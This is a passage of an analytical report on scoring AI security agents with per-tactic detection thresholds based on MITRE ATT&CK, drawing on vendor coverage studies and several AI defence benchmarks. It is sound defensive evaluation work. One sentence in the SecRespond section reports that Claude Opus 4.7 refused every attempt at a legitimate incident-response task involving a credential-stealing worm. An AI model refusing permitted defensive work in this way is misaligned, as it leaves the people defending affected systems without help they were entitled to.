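| Initial Access | 9 | 56% | 78% |
| Execution | 12 | 50% | 83% |
| Persistence | 19 | 63% | 95% |
| Privilege Escalation | 13 | 85% | 92% |
| Defense Evasion | 42 | 48% | 76% |
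| Credential Access | 16 | 38% | 81% |
| Discovery | 30 | 27% | 80% |
| Lateral Movement | 9 | 22% | 56% |
| Collection | 17 | 24% | 71% |
| Command and Control | 16 | 19% | 69% |
| Exfiltration | 9 | 11% | 44% |
| Impact | 13 | 8% | 92% |

All three products had rules for 85% of the techniques under Privilege Escalation, but they had no Reconnaissance technique in common. Under Impact, where attackers destroy data or disrupt systems, the products together covered 12 of the 13 techniques but had only one in common. Overall, though, the vendors had similar priorities. When Virkud and colleagues ranked the techniques by each product's share of rules, the rankings had correlations of 0.63 to 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order.

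A company that bought all three products would have had rules for about 70% of the techniques in the average tactic. If it had required 50% in every tactic, the combined rules would have fallen short on Reconnaissance, Resource Development and Exfiltration. The company might still have detected most thefts of data, because the figures give every technique equal weight and attackers may mostly use the four Exfiltration techniques for which rules existed.

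Virkud and colleagues also examined Sigma, a public collection of rules that anyone can contribute to. Its 2,195 rules covered all 14 tactics and 79% of the techniques, well above the commercial products. But contributed rules may not all go through the same quality checks. Sigma's coverage also fell when the less critical rules were excluded.

### Why 53 techniques had no rule

Fifty-three of the 191 techniques (28%) had no rule in any of the three commercial products. Three of the researchers read MITRE's description and detection advice for each of the 53 and agreed on the likely reasons, sometimes more than one per technique.

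The most common reason, for 21 techniques, was that no effective method of detection existed. MITRE warns of this problem for 14 of them. One is Execution Guardrails, in which malware checks that it has reached the intended victim before doing anything else. The malware does this by gathering information about the system, and a rule to detect this would produce many false alarms.

Another 13 techniques target infrastructure other than the computers that the products monitor, and 8 take place on other organisations' systems, such as social media sites. Rules for 9 would depend on which services the customer uses, and for another 9 MITRE's advice on detection was too vague to turn into a rule. Detecting 4 requires following a chain of events, which rules for single actions often can't do. The remaining reasons, such as the use of hardware or USB drives in an attack, applied to only a few techniques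 each. The researchers found no explanation for 2 techniques, including Browser Information Discovery, which should be visible in ordinary system logs.

A gap in coverage can therefore be an oversight or a sensible decision, and the percentage doesn't show which. Virkud and colleagues argue that a vendor who tried to cover everything might have to accept worse rules. But their reasons apply less well to AI agents. An agent that investigates over many steps may be able to follow a chain of events or learn which services a company normally uses, so it may detect some of the 53 techniques, though no agent can find activity that leaves nothing in the logs it searches.

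### The same threat under different labels

Comparing two products' coverage makes sense only if their vendors apply the labels in the same way. To check this, Virkud and colleagues searched the rules for named malware, attacker groups, software vulnerabilities and other specific threats. They found 191, of which 37 appeared in the rules of at least two products. No two products shared a technique label for 19 of the 37, and the labels matched completely for only one threat. All three products had rules for FIN7, one of the groups that MITRE imitated in its 2020 round. The vendors labeled these rules with 14 techniques in total, and no two vendors used the same one.

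Some of this disagreement is harmless. A group like FIN7 does many things, and the vendors may have written rules for different ones. But in several cases the rules would catch the same event. Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious uses of `nslookup`, a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic filed its rule under Command and Control, the tactic in which attackers communicate with machines they have taken over, while Splunk filed its rule under Exfiltration, the theft of data. Virkud and colleagues consider both choices reasonable, but an analyst using Elastic would suspect remote control and one using Splunk would suspect theft.

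Even a single vendor can label similar rules inconsistently. Carbon Black had two rules for the NotPetya malware that looked for programs started by LSASS, the Windows login process. The narrower rule looked for four particular programs and was labeled with a technique for starting software automatically at boot or logon. The broader rule would catch the same four, but it was also labeled OS Credential Dumping, so only it counted toward Credential Access.

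When Virkud and colleagues showed MITRE their results, one staff member replied that varied labels might not be a problem and could even be good. That seems right for an experienced analyst who uses a label as a first hint. But varied labels can change whether an agent passes a per-tactic minimum, especially on a tactic with few events. In the two-agent example, Agent B found 6 of the 10 Exfiltration events. Suppose 3 of those 6 were `nslookup` queries, and the evaluator filed them under Command and Control, as Elastic did. Exfiltration would then have 7 events, of which B found 3. Its recall there would fall from 60% to 43%, and B would fail the 50% minimum even though it found the same events.

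### Rules that exist but do not work

The rules in this research date from 2022, and the vendors have had four years to change them. ATT&CK has also grown, so Carbon Black's 105 techniques, which were 55% of the total in 2022, would be 46% of the 227 techniques in the current version.

*Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Conifers assessed 14,652 detection rules across its customers' tools. In the average organisation, 47% needed attention. Some contained errors that stopped them from ever firing on the technique in their label, some searched the wrong table, and others depended on logs that had stopped arriving or changed format. The rest duplicated other rules or raised so many false alarms that analysts learned to ignore them. All of them still appeared as deployed on a coverage dashboard.

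The 47% is therefore not the share of rules that detect nothing, since a duplicate rule may still work. Conifers also has a commercial interest in the result. It describes itself as the developer of an AI platform for SOCs in the press release it published with the study in September, *New Research Finds Nearly 40% of Known Relevant Threats Lack Coverage* (2026), and the researchers recommend AI as the way to close the gaps. The sample consists of the company's own customers, who may differ from other organisations.

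These kinds of failure are still plausible. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a client in Germany who complained that the team monitoring its network had failed to detect certain activity. The client had never forwarded the logs from the affected systems.

Conifers also found that organisations had reliable protection against 64% of the ATT&CK techniques relevant to them. This is higher than the 48–55% that Virkud and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that coverage has improved since 2022, because Conifers left out techniques that did not apply to the organisation, whereas Virkud and colleagues counted all 191. CardinalOps, another vendor, examined more than 13,000 rules in hundreds of working SIEMs. Its headline result, reported in Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, implies coverage of only 21%. Virkud and colleagues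 measured the rules that vendors supply, Conifers measured the protection that organisations have against relevant techniques, and CardinalOps measured the rules in companies' SIEMs against the whole catalogue.

Recall avoids part of this problem, because a rule that never fires finds no events and gets no credit. But a recall score applies only to the logs in the test. An agent that scored well in the test would miss as much as a rule would at the German client, whose logs never arrived.

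### Tactics largely outside the defender's view

A threshold for every tactic assumes that a defender can observe every tactic. Two tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development, are mostly preparation, much of which happens before the attacker touches the victim's network. In *Develop Capabilities* (2020), which describes a Resource Development technique, MITRE warns that the target cannot see much of this activity. It gives the examples of Kimsuky, a North Korean group that built its own tool for sending phishing emails, and Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that attended training courses on foreign IT products, including Cisco's. The companies these groups later attacked would have had no record of either activity. MITRE suggests that defenders concentrate on related stages of the attack instead.

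This is a serious objection to a coverage target, because a company that wanted rules for half of the techniques under every tactic would need rules for things it can't observe. It is a weaker objection to a minimum on recall, because a tester calculates recall only over events in the log, and Salt Typhoon's training courses would never be among them. If the log has no events under Resource Development, then $M_t$ is zero, the recall $F_t/M_t$ is undefined, and the tester has to leave the tactic out. A minimum for "every tactic" therefore applies only to the tactics that left traces in that test.

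Those traces can be a poor sample of the tactic. Some reconnaissance is visible, such as scanning a company's servers, and MITRE included the tactic in its 2025 product tests. An agent could find every scan, and so have 100% recall on Reconnaissance, even if the attackers had also studied the company's employees on social media, which left no traces for the agent to find.

MITRE's guidance is also a reason not to treat all tactics alike. MITRE states that organisations face different threats and that "not every tactic or technique will apply to everyone", and it recommends prioritising the relevant ones. This is advice on where to spend effort, and MITRE did not write it with AI agents in mind. Still, an organisation that followed it would have reason to set different thresholds for different tactics, or none for some of them.

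### One event, several tactics

Tactics often overlap, which also complicates setting a threshold for each one. The version of ATT&CK that Virkud and colleagues used had 191 techniques but 222 entries across its tactics, because some techniques appeared under more than one. According to MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2020), attackers may use a local account's login for Initial Access, Persistence, Privilege Escalation or Defense Evasion. NetSPI cites a single registry command that fell under two techniques and three tactics.

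An agent can pass or fail depending on whether the evaluator counts an event that fits several tactics once or under each of them. Suppose an agent finds 4 of the 10 events in a test that fall only under Persistence, and all 10 logins with stolen accounts. If the evaluator counts the logins under both Persistence and Initial Access, the agent's recall on Persistence is 14 out of 20, or 70%. If the evaluator counts them only under Initial Access, it is 4 out of 10, or 40%, and the agent fails a 50% minimum.

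Choosing one tactic for each event requires judgement, and evaluators may disagree, as Elastic and Splunk did over `nslookup`. Counting an event under several tactics avoids that choice, but a single missed login can then lower recall on four tactics, so an agent with one weakness may appear to have four.

### MITRE's changes to the list

MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year and released the current version, version 20, on 13 October 2026. Version 19, released on 28 April, split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, raising the number of tactics from 14 to 15. Stealth covers attackers' attempts to hide their actions or make them look normal, while Defense Impairment covers disabling or breaking security tools, for example by switching off an EDR product.

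Defense Evasion used to be by far the largest tactic. In version 16.1 it contained 44 techniques, while Lateral Movement and Exfiltration had 9 each, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. A threshold on Defense Evasion applied to a much broader range of behaviour than the same threshold on Exfiltration.

When MITRE split Defense Evasion in two, it also moved some techniques to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation, as Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains. Stealth took over Defense Evasion's identification number, TA0005. Alerts from before an Elastic customer updates a rule keep their old label, so a search for TA0005 can return both old Defense Evasion alerts and new Stealth alerts. An evaluator who compared an agent's recall on TA0005 before and after the change would be comparing results for two different sets of behaviour. MITRE's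 own pages still contain the old name. For example, the page on Develop Capabilities, last edited in September 2026, advises defenders to look for activity during "Defense Evasion".

The security company D3 Security points out in *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* that no attacker behaved differently that day. But a rule that requires 50% on every tactic now has one more condition.

### Redrawing the categories

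The two-agent example shows how much such changes can matter. In the original test, Agent B passes a 50% minimum because its lowest recall is 55%, and Agent A fails because it finds nothing under Exfiltration.

Suppose MITRE split Execution, which has 100 malicious events, into two tactics with 60 and 40 events. B found 55 of the 100, with 45 in the larger tactic and 10 in the smaller. Its recall is now 75% on the larger and 25% on the smaller, so B fails.

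Now suppose that they keep Execution as it is and merge Discovery, Credential Access and Exfiltration into one tactic, which also has 100 events. A found 54 of the Discovery events, 12 of the Credential Access events and none of the Exfiltration events, so it scores 66% on the merged tactic. A passes with that score and its 90% on Execution.

If they make both changes, the original verdict is reversed:

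| Categories | A's lowest recall | B's lowest recall | Passes at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 0% | 55% | B |
| Execution split | 0% | 25% | Neither |
| The other three merged | 66% | 55% | Both |
| Both changes | 66% | 25% | A |

Each agent has flagged the same events throughout, and pooled recall stays at 78% for A and 55.5% for B. (A's lowest recall in the last row is 66% however its 10 missed Execution events fall. Even if all 10 were in the group of 40, it would have found 30 of them, or 75%.)

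The effect always goes in the same direction. When every event has one tactic, the recall on a merged tactic is a weighted average of the recalls on its parts:

$$r_{\text{merged}} = \frac{M_1 r_1 + M_2 r_2}{M_1 + M_2} \ge \min(r_1, r_2)$$

Merging tactics can therefore never lower an agent's minimum, so splitting them can never raise it. Merging all tactics into one would make the minimum equal pooled recall. If each tactic held a single event, every recall would be either 0% or 100%, and an agent would have to find every event to pass a 50% minimum. How strict that minimum is depends partly on how finely the catalogue divides attackers' behaviour.

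Defenders of the rule can reply that any report of strengths and weaknesses needs categories. Without them, the report gives only a total such as A's 78%, which hides the complete failure on Exfiltration. Defenders can add that ATT&CK's categories are public and that MITRE did not draw them up to help or harm any particular agent. An evaluator who names the ATT&CK version and assigns every event to a tactic before any agent runs can't regroup the events afterwards to get a preferred result.

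The reply largely deals with manipulation, although an evaluator can still choose which attacks to include and has some freedom in labelling them. The result still depends on where the category boundaries happen to fall, but that isn't always a fault. Splitting Execution makes B fail because B missed 30 of the 40 events in one group, a real weakness that the broader category had concealed. Whether this weakness should count against B depends on whether the new group differs from the rest of Execution in a way that matters to a defender, which can't be calculated from the scores.

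Evaluators can check whether a verdict depends on the ATT&CK version. Because an agent's answers are a list of flagged events, an evaluator can relabel a test from before April 2026 with the current tactics and recalculate the recalls without rerunning the agent. If the agent passes with 14 tactics but fails with 15, the new recalls also show whether it fell short on Stealth, Defense Impairment, or a tactic that received techniques from the old Defense Evasion category.

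## The 50% per-tactic pass bar in the Cyber Defense Benchmark

The Cyber Defense Benchmark applies a per-tactic minimum to AI agents. Chona and colleagues published it on 21 April 2026 and revised the paper twice in the next two days. Co-author Ambuj Kumar is the founder and chief executive of Simbian, a Californian company that sells AI security agents. The best model found about 4% of the malicious events and failed. Simbian also reports that it averaged 46% per tactic. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and the explanation affects what an agent must do to pass.

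### How a test run works

The benchmark starts from 106 recorded attack procedures, which cover 86 ATT&CK sub-techniques. The recordings come from Security-Datasets, a public collection of logs that researchers captured while running attacks. Because the collection is public, a language model may have seen the recordings in training. A simulator therefore shifts the timestamps and disguises the names in them. Jacobs (2026) says in *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* that it uses random computer names and network addresses.

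The simulator combines the recordings into campaigns, each a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log records. The records come from the Windows security log and Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that logs activity such as program starts in more detail. Chona and colleagues used 26 campaigns covering 105 of the 106 procedures, or about four per campaign if none appears twice.

The agent searches the database with queries in SQL, the standard database language. It may run 50 queries, according to *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, an article from the security conference Black Hat MEA. The models worked in a simple "ReAct" loop, which Williams (2026), in *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*, describes as reasoning step by step while taking actions. The paper's abstract says the agent gets no guided questions or hints at the start, while Black Hat MEA says it gets a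 threat briefing. Both could be true if the briefing is general.

To score, the agent has to submit the exact time of a malicious event. Each of these times is called a "flag", a term from capture-the-flag hacking contests. The agent doesn't know how many flags there are. *Why AI still struggles to defend against cyberattacks* (2026), a news summary by the exam-preparation company Vision IAS, gives an example with 159 malicious events. That would be one or two records in every thousand in a database of this size.

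Jacobs points out that an attacker who gains full control of a machine knows the attack has worked, but a defender gets no comparable signal that the search is complete. Some models stopped before using all their queries because they treated the search as complete.

### Where the correct answers come from

Chona and colleagues derived the correct answers from the public Sigma rules. A usable rule has to specify which kind of log to search, what patterns to look for and how to combine them. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026), a project to train a language model on these rules, collected 3,635, of which 3,072 were generic detection rules and only 130 were specifically for threat hunting.

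An answer key based on rules makes scoring quick and repeatable, because no person or second language model has to judge the agent's answers. But if an event counts as malicious only when a rule matches it, an agent gets no credit for finding part of an attack that no rule covers.

The key may also contain several flags for one action. For example, dumping LSASS memory can leave two records, each of which might match a different rule. A human analyst would report one credential theft, but the agent would have to submit the times of both records to get full credit.

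### The pass rule

Chona and colleagues define a passing score as at least 50% recall on every ATT&CK tactic, which they call "the minimum bar for unsupervised SOC deployment". Taken literally, this means an agent must pass before it can work alone, but it may also have to meet other requirements. For example, the rule sets no limit on wrong flags.

The abstract states the rule but gives no reason for choosing 50% over 40% or 80%, or for applying the threshold to every tactic instead of the average. Simbian's press release of 28 April says that no model earned a passing score but doesn't mention the rule. It also says that every model "effectively missed entire attack categories", so the rule may come from a concern about blind spots. That concern could justify some minimum on every tactic, but it doesn't explain the choice of 50%.

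Some coverage of the benchmark omits the per-tactic requirement. MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* reports that the best model averaged 46% and that a score of 50% was needed to pass. That model scored below 50% on most tactics, and a model averaging 55% could still fail, but a reader of the article would conclude that the best model fell 4 points short. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), since updated to include the benchmark, describes it in one sentence, which says that current models "fail badly" and mentions neither tactics nor a pass mark.

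### The scores from April 2026

The paper's 23 April version reports on five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Opus 4.6 did best, submitting correct flags for 3.8% of the malicious events on average and reaching 50% on 5 of 13 tactics. The other four models didn't reach 50% on any tactic, and no model found every flag in any run.

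Five days later Simbian announced results for 11 models, including some from Alibaba, MiniMax and DeepSeek. Again none passed and Opus 4.6 came first, ahead of its own successor, Opus 4.7, which MSSP Alert lists among the models tested. Black Hat MEA gives details for three of the 11:

| Model | Malicious events found | Coverage score | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.49% | 0.46 | $17.98 |
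| GPT-5 | 2.24% | 0.17 | $1.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.44% | not given | $0.19 |

Opus 4.6 found about three times as many events as Gemini 3 Flash at nearly 100 times the cost. Opus's share of events found is higher in the announcement than the 3.8% in the paper. The announcement doesn't explain the difference, but Simbian may have added runs or changed how it averaged them.

These scores date from April 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released much stronger models since then, and Simbian appears to have published no results for them. The scores therefore can't show whether an agent available in December 2026 would pass.

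They also provide little evidence about whether a per-tactic minimum is better than the alternatives, because every rule gives the same result at a 50% threshold. Opus 4.6 fails on the share of events found (4.49%), on the tactic average (46%) and on individual tactics such as Collection (25%). The choice of rule would have mattered at a 40% threshold, where Opus 4.6 would pass on the tactic average but fail on Collection.

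### 4% of the events but 46% per tactic

Simbian says Opus 4.6 "detected an average of 46% of attack evidence per MITRE tactic". A tactic average can differ from pooled recall, as it did for Agent A in the two-agent example (55% and 78%), but a gap as large as the one between 46% and 4.49% is much harder to produce.

Jacobs reports two of the model's per-tactic scores: 63% on Resource Development, its best tactic, and 25% on Collection. If 25% were its lowest score and every event had exactly one tactic, pooled recall would be a weighted average of scores between 25% and 63%, so it could not be 4.49%.

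The model may have done worse on some other tactic, but the arithmetic leaves little room for this. Thirteen scores that average 46% add up to 598 points. The five tactics on which the model reached 50% can supply at most 5 × 63 = 315 of these, and Collection supplies 25. The other seven must therefore supply at least 258, although each of them is below 50. If one of the seven was low enough to drag pooled recall down to 4.49%, at most one other could have been much below 25%. About four-fifths of all the malicious events would then have to fall under those two tactics. (This combines the paper's count of tactics with the average that Simbian announced five days later, so it is only approximate.)

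It seems more likely that the two figures measure different things than that one or two very noisy tactics produced this pattern. Black Hat MEA lists the 0.46 as a "coverage score", separately from the share of flags found. Neither the abstract nor Simbian's press release explains how the per-tactic figure is calculated.

Simbian may be counting attack procedures instead of events. In a campaign with four procedures that each produce 40 malicious events, an agent might flag three events from each of two procedures and none from the others. It would have found 6 of the 160 events (3.75%) but detected two of the four procedures (50%). CrowdStrike's 100% claim similarly counted steps instead of sub-steps.

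Simbian may instead be counting events but averaging the recalls over campaigns, so that a campaign with one event under a tactic counts as much as a campaign with 99. A hypothetical test with two campaigns shows how far this can move the result:

| | Discovery | Collection | All events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign 1 | 1 of 1 found | 0 of 99 found | 1% |
| Campaign 2 | 0 of 99 found | 1 of 1 found | 1% |
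| Average of the two recalls | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Recall with the events added together | 1% | 1% | 1% |

This agent has missed 198 of 200 events, yet on the campaign averages it reaches 50% on both tactics and passes.

A third possibility is that the per-tactic figure includes malicious events that appeared in the agent's query results but that the agent never submitted. Vision IAS says that models failed to act on suspicious activity they had spotted, and gives the example of Opus 4.6 with 113 of 159 malicious events, or 71%. That share would make sense if it counted events the model had seen. But Vision IAS is a second-hand summary, and it says the model "flagged" the 113, which contradicts the point of the example. The abstract also says that agents must explicitly flag what they find. If the per-tactic figure did include events that were only retrieved, it would resemble visibility in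 MITRE's older product tests, which gave credit for a log record without an alert.

Other explanations require extreme assumptions. Simbian might have combined several attempts at the same campaign and counted every event found at least once. Black Hat MEA reports more than 880 runs for 11 models, or about three attempts per model at each campaign if Simbian divided them evenly. Even if the three attempts found entirely different events, together they would cover only about 13% of the total.

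Counting events under several tactics doesn't easily explain the gap either. If the lowest score was 25%, each event the model found would have to count under more than five tactics on average, even if each missed event counted under only one. Some events might have no tactic, which would lower the total without lowering any tactic's score, but more than 80% of the events would have to be unlabelled to explain the gap.

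Counting by procedure and averaging over campaigns both fit the published figures without such assumptions, and Simbian may have done both. If it counted by procedure, the pass rule is much easier to meet than "50% recall" suggests. An agent would need to flag only one event from each of half the attacks under each tactic, and could miss most of the malicious events. That may be the more useful requirement, because a SOC needs a lead on each attack, and an analyst can then look for the related records. Averaging over campaigns is harder to defend, because an agent can pass by doing well only in campaigns where there is little to find.

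How far Opus 4.6 was from passing also depends on which measure the rule uses. If the rule applied to the share of events found, the model would have to find about 11 times as many. If it applied to the per-tactic figures, the model's score on Collection would have to double, and its scores on seven other tactics would have to rise by varying amounts. A newer model might meet the per-tactic requirement long before it found enough events to meet the other.

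### Twelve tactics or thirteen

The abstract says the 106 procedures span 12 tactics but reports the best model's results over 13. ATT&CK had 14 at the time. The mismatch may be a mistake, since Chona and colleagues revised the paper twice in two days, or it could come from two sets of labels. Sigma rules can carry their own ATT&CK labels, and if the benchmark takes an event's tactic from the rule that matched it, a rule could add a tactic that none of the recordings was meant to demonstrate.

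This might also explain why the model's best tactic was Resource Development. Windows logs from the victim's computers can't show an attacker buying software, only the software running later. One Resource Development technique, Obtain Capabilities, includes acquiring tools such as PsExec, which the intruders used at the Polish plant. A rule that detects such a tool on a victim's computer might carry that label, although the event it matches could equally belong under Execution.

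If so, the 63% measures how well Opus 4.6 recognises attackers' tools in use, and hardly measures how well it detects preparation. Resource Development might then be the thirteenth tactic, which would explain both oddities, but the published figures don't confirm this.

Leaving out Resource Development would not have changed the verdict in April. Opus 4.6 would have reached 50% on 4 of 12 tactics, and its average would have dropped from 46% to about 45%. But a stronger model could do well on the other 12 tactics and still fail a per-tactic minimum because it found too few of the events that happened to be labeled Resource Development.

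The number of tactics may also have changed since the paper. Simbian announced its results on 28 April, the day MITRE split Defense Evasion in two. If Simbian relabelled its events to match, "every tactic" would probably include one more than before.

### Simbian's interest in the result

Simbian concludes that language models need a "harness" to defend a network, meaning software around the model that supplies information about a company's computers and users, retrieves data in a fixed way and keeps the investigation going. Simbian sells such software. *Simbian debuts AI Threat Hunt Agent with Microsoft Sentinel link* (Knowles, 2025) reported its launch of a threat-hunting product six months before the benchmark. Poor results for models without a harness strengthen the case for buying one, so Simbian had a commercial reason to prefer a hard test and a strict pass rule.

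This doesn't make the scores wrong. The recordings, the Sigma rules and ATT&CK are all public, and the scoring leaves no room for a judge to favour anyone. Richard Stiennon, an industry analyst quoted in Simbian's press release, praises the benchmark as hard to game. But the features he mentions, such as altered names and fixed scoring, mostly stop a model from getting credit it hasn't earned, and don't show that Simbian chose a suitable threshold.

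The results also don't show that a harness solves the problem. According to the press release, the models all worked in a simple loop, so the benchmark didn't compare the same model with and without a harness. The published scores show a threefold difference between models in the share of events found, and they can't support Jacobs's suggestion that a SOC should care more about the platform than about the model.

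Kumar's comparison of attack and defence has a similar weakness. He told MSSP Alert that the 4.49% score was shocking because Anthropic had described its Claude Mythos Preview model as better than most humans at cyberattacks. But Opus 4.6, an older and weaker model, got that score. A fair comparison would test the same model on both tasks.

Simbian claims "95% accuracy in production enterprise environments" for its own technology. The press release doesn't specify what the 95% is a share of, break it down by tactic, or give a benchmark score for Simbian's agents. Accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that were correct, which can be high even when recall is zero. In a log of 100,000 records with 159 malicious ones, an agent that flagged nothing would classify 99.8% correctly. Simbian may well mean something more demanding, such as the share of alerts on which its agents reached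 the right conclusion. Even then, a customer could not tell from the 95% whether the product meets the minimum that Simbian's benchmark sets for other companies' models, which is 50% on every tactic.

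## How other tests of AI security agents add up their results

The Cyber Defense Benchmark is unusual in having a pass mark. Most other researchers who test AI models on security work publish averages and leave readers to decide what is good enough. Several also publish results by stage, incident or tactic, so readers can apply Simbian's 50% minimum to them and see which models would pass. None of these researchers designed a test around that threshold, and 50% is harder to reach in some tests than in others. But applying it shows how much the verdict depends on the rule used to judge the same answers.

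### Weighted stages and partial credit

Chakraborty and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, test whether an agent can write detection rules. The agent gets a description of an attack, a library of 37 threat reports, and logs that the researchers recorded while running attacks. An easy task is to catch an attacker who schedules commands with the Linux program `at`. The agent has to produce a Sigma rule and a working query in KQL, Microsoft's query language. The researchers score five stages from 0 to 1 and add them up with fixed weights:

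$$R = 0.125\,r_{\text{report}} + 0.075\,r_{\text{technique}} + 0.10\,r_{\text{data}} + 0.05\,r_{\text{query}} + 0.65\,r_{\text{rule}}$$

The first four terms reward the agent for finding the relevant report, naming the right ATT&CK techniques, looking in the right log tables, and running at least two successful queries. For the last term, the researchers check which events the finished query returns, and a language model grades the Sigma rule.

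Claude Opus 4.6 came first among 16 model configurations, with 0.637 over 50 tasks. Nine of the 16 reached a total of 0.5, but only Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 reached 0.5 at every stage. Ranked by their weakest stage, those two would swap places. (The paper prints the last stage only after weighting, so these figures divide it by 0.65.)

Minimum scores don't suit these stages. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort wrote rules that scored about 0.52, as did Opus 4.5's, but it would fail the minimum because it ran fewer than two successful queries on 62% of the tasks. A security team uses the finished rule and has little reason to care how many queries came before it. Requiring a minimum in every category makes sense only if doing badly in any one of them harms the user, which may be true of tactics but isn't true of intermediate steps.

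The total also hides a large difference between platforms. The 16 configurations averaged 0.585 on Linux, 0.517 on Microsoft's service for running software in containers, and 0.282 on its wider cloud. The overall average is 0.514 because half of the tasks are on Linux and only eight are in the cloud category. If the three platforms counted equally, it would be 0.461, which would turn a pass into a fail if the pass mark were 0.5. The comparison also mixes in task difficulty, because all eight cloud tasks are hard, multi-step attacks and many of the Linux tasks are easy.

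Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2026), in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, give partial credit within each answer. They simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and used a language model to write questions about them, 589 of which form the test. A question supplies an alert and some related details, and asks for a fact that the agent can reach only by following a trail through 57 log tables. A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can still earn something if it contains facts from along the trail:

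$$r = \sum_{k \in S} 0.4^{k}$$

An agent that gets the final answer wrong can still earn partial credit for the correct steps its answer contains. The step just before the solution is worth 0.4, the one before that 0.16, and so on, so an agent that names both but gets the answer wrong earns 0.56. Because the average reward includes this partial credit, the best one, 0.606 for Claude Opus 4.5, doesn't mean that the model answered 61% of the questions correctly.

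Wu and colleagues report the average reward for each attack. Opus 4.5, which had the highest overall score, got 0.491 on a long intrusion that began with a phishing link. GPT-5.1 came second overall with 0.582, and its lowest result, on the same attack, was 0.506. If the test required at least 0.5 on every attack, GPT-5.1 would be the only one of 19 models to pass. However, about one more correct answer on the 98 questions about that intrusion would have brought Opus 4.5 up to the threshold.

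The agents in this test also benefit from other tools' detections, because the database includes alerts. When Wu and colleagues removed the alerts, the reward of GPT-4o, an older model, fell from 0.260 to 0.213. With only the alerts, it was 0.459, partly because the researchers built the questions from the alert tables. These scores therefore don't show how well an agent would hunt for an attack that had triggered no alerts.

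### Whole incidents or single tactics

An evaluator can also score each incident separately, which may give a different verdict from scoring by tactic. Suppose a log contains two attacks, each with ten malicious events under each of four tactics. One agent finds every event in the first attack and none in the second. Its recall is 50% on every tactic, so it passes Simbian's minimum despite missing the second attack entirely. Another agent finds every event in both attacks except the data theft. It finds 75% of the events in each attack but fails because its recall on Exfiltration is zero.

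*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, includes enough detail to compare the two approaches on real results. The researchers broke into ten servers, each in a different way, and copied the disks. An agent gets one copy, along with a security product's alerts and scan results, and has to report what happened and plan the clean-up. Only 30–40% of the attackers' actions triggered alerts, so the agent has to find traces of the rest on the disk.

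The researchers divided the ten incidents into 280 checkpoints. Each is worth up to 3 points for detection (finding the problem, giving evidence and identifying the cause) and up to 2 for planning (whether the fix is correct and whether it is complete). Three language models from different companies grade the reports. On a sample that a human expert also graded, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the expert's.

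None of the 23 models completely detected and remedied any of the ten incidents, so all of them score zero by that all-or-nothing standard, even though Claude Opus 4.7 earned 79.0% of the detection points and MiniMax M2.5 earned 52.4%. This result is a good reason not to leave an agent to clean up a server alone, but a buyer can't use it to choose between models.

The paper's averages and its two sets of categories allow less extreme rules. One set is the ten incidents, and the other is five capabilities: finding the attacker's files, processes and network addresses; finding the mechanisms that preserve the attacker's access; spotting weak settings; confirming vulnerabilities; and investigating well overall. Only the second capability closely matches an ATT&CK tactic, Persistence.

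| Rule, with a threshold of 50% | Models that pass on detection | Models that pass on planning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 23 of 23 | 10 of 23 |
| Every capability | 14 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| Every incident | 11 of 23 | 0 of 23 |

Requiring a minimum score on each capability passes different models than requiring one on each incident. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored at least 68% on every detection capability but only 42% on one incident, in which the attacker got into a Windows server by guessing a remote-login password. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored at least 51% on every incident but only 42% on confirming vulnerabilities.

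The best models failed only narrowly at planning, with top scores of 49.4% for planning the removal of persistence mechanisms and 49.3% on the hardest incident. When Wang and colleagues gave some models written procedures based on an incident-response team's experience, Opus 4.7's score on that removal task rose from 49% to 75%. The procedures didn't always help, and GLM-5.1's detection got worse on two incidents. Still, the zeros in the table partly reflect what the agents were given to work with, which a company could change without changing the model.

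Opus 4.7's first place also depends on how its refusals are scored. It refused every attempt at an incident involving a self-spreading malicious software package that steals credentials, so Wang and colleagues averaged its other nine results. Scoring that incident as zero would be more realistic for a company with the worm on its server, and would lower Opus 4.7's detection score to 71.1% and its rank from first to eighth.

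*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports averages over a much larger set of attacks. Legion Security, the company behind the benchmark, simulated businesses whose employees generate hundreds of thousands of log events, and inserted 74 attack scenarios. The agent starts from a single alert. Some harmless activity, such as travelling staff logging in from abroad, resembles an attack, so false alarms are likely.

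The researchers report several measures separately. Event recall is the share of attack events that came up at any point in the investigation, and findings recall is the share of expected conclusions that the agent included in its report. They also calculate recall and precision for indicators of compromise, such as the attacker's internet addresses. Across five ways of organising the agent with GPT-5.5, indicator recall was 82–88% and precision was 61–72%.

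An event can count toward event recall even if the agent never reports it, and the difference between what an agent comes across and what it reports can determine whether it passes. A team of agents running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came across 64% of the attack events but reported only 37% of the expected findings.

Amouyal and colleagues also split GPT-5.5's results by difficulty, and the averages at all three levels are above 50% on every measure. The model did much worse on some individual scenarios. In one, a fraudster diverts invoice payments through ordinary-looking emails spread over weeks, and event recall ranged from 37% to 76%. Event recall was 49% for malicious browser extensions. The model was also weak at detecting staff who download files in bulk before resigning. They use their own valid logins, so no single event looks malicious. A company worried mainly about fraud and dishonest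 employees would learn little from the averages.

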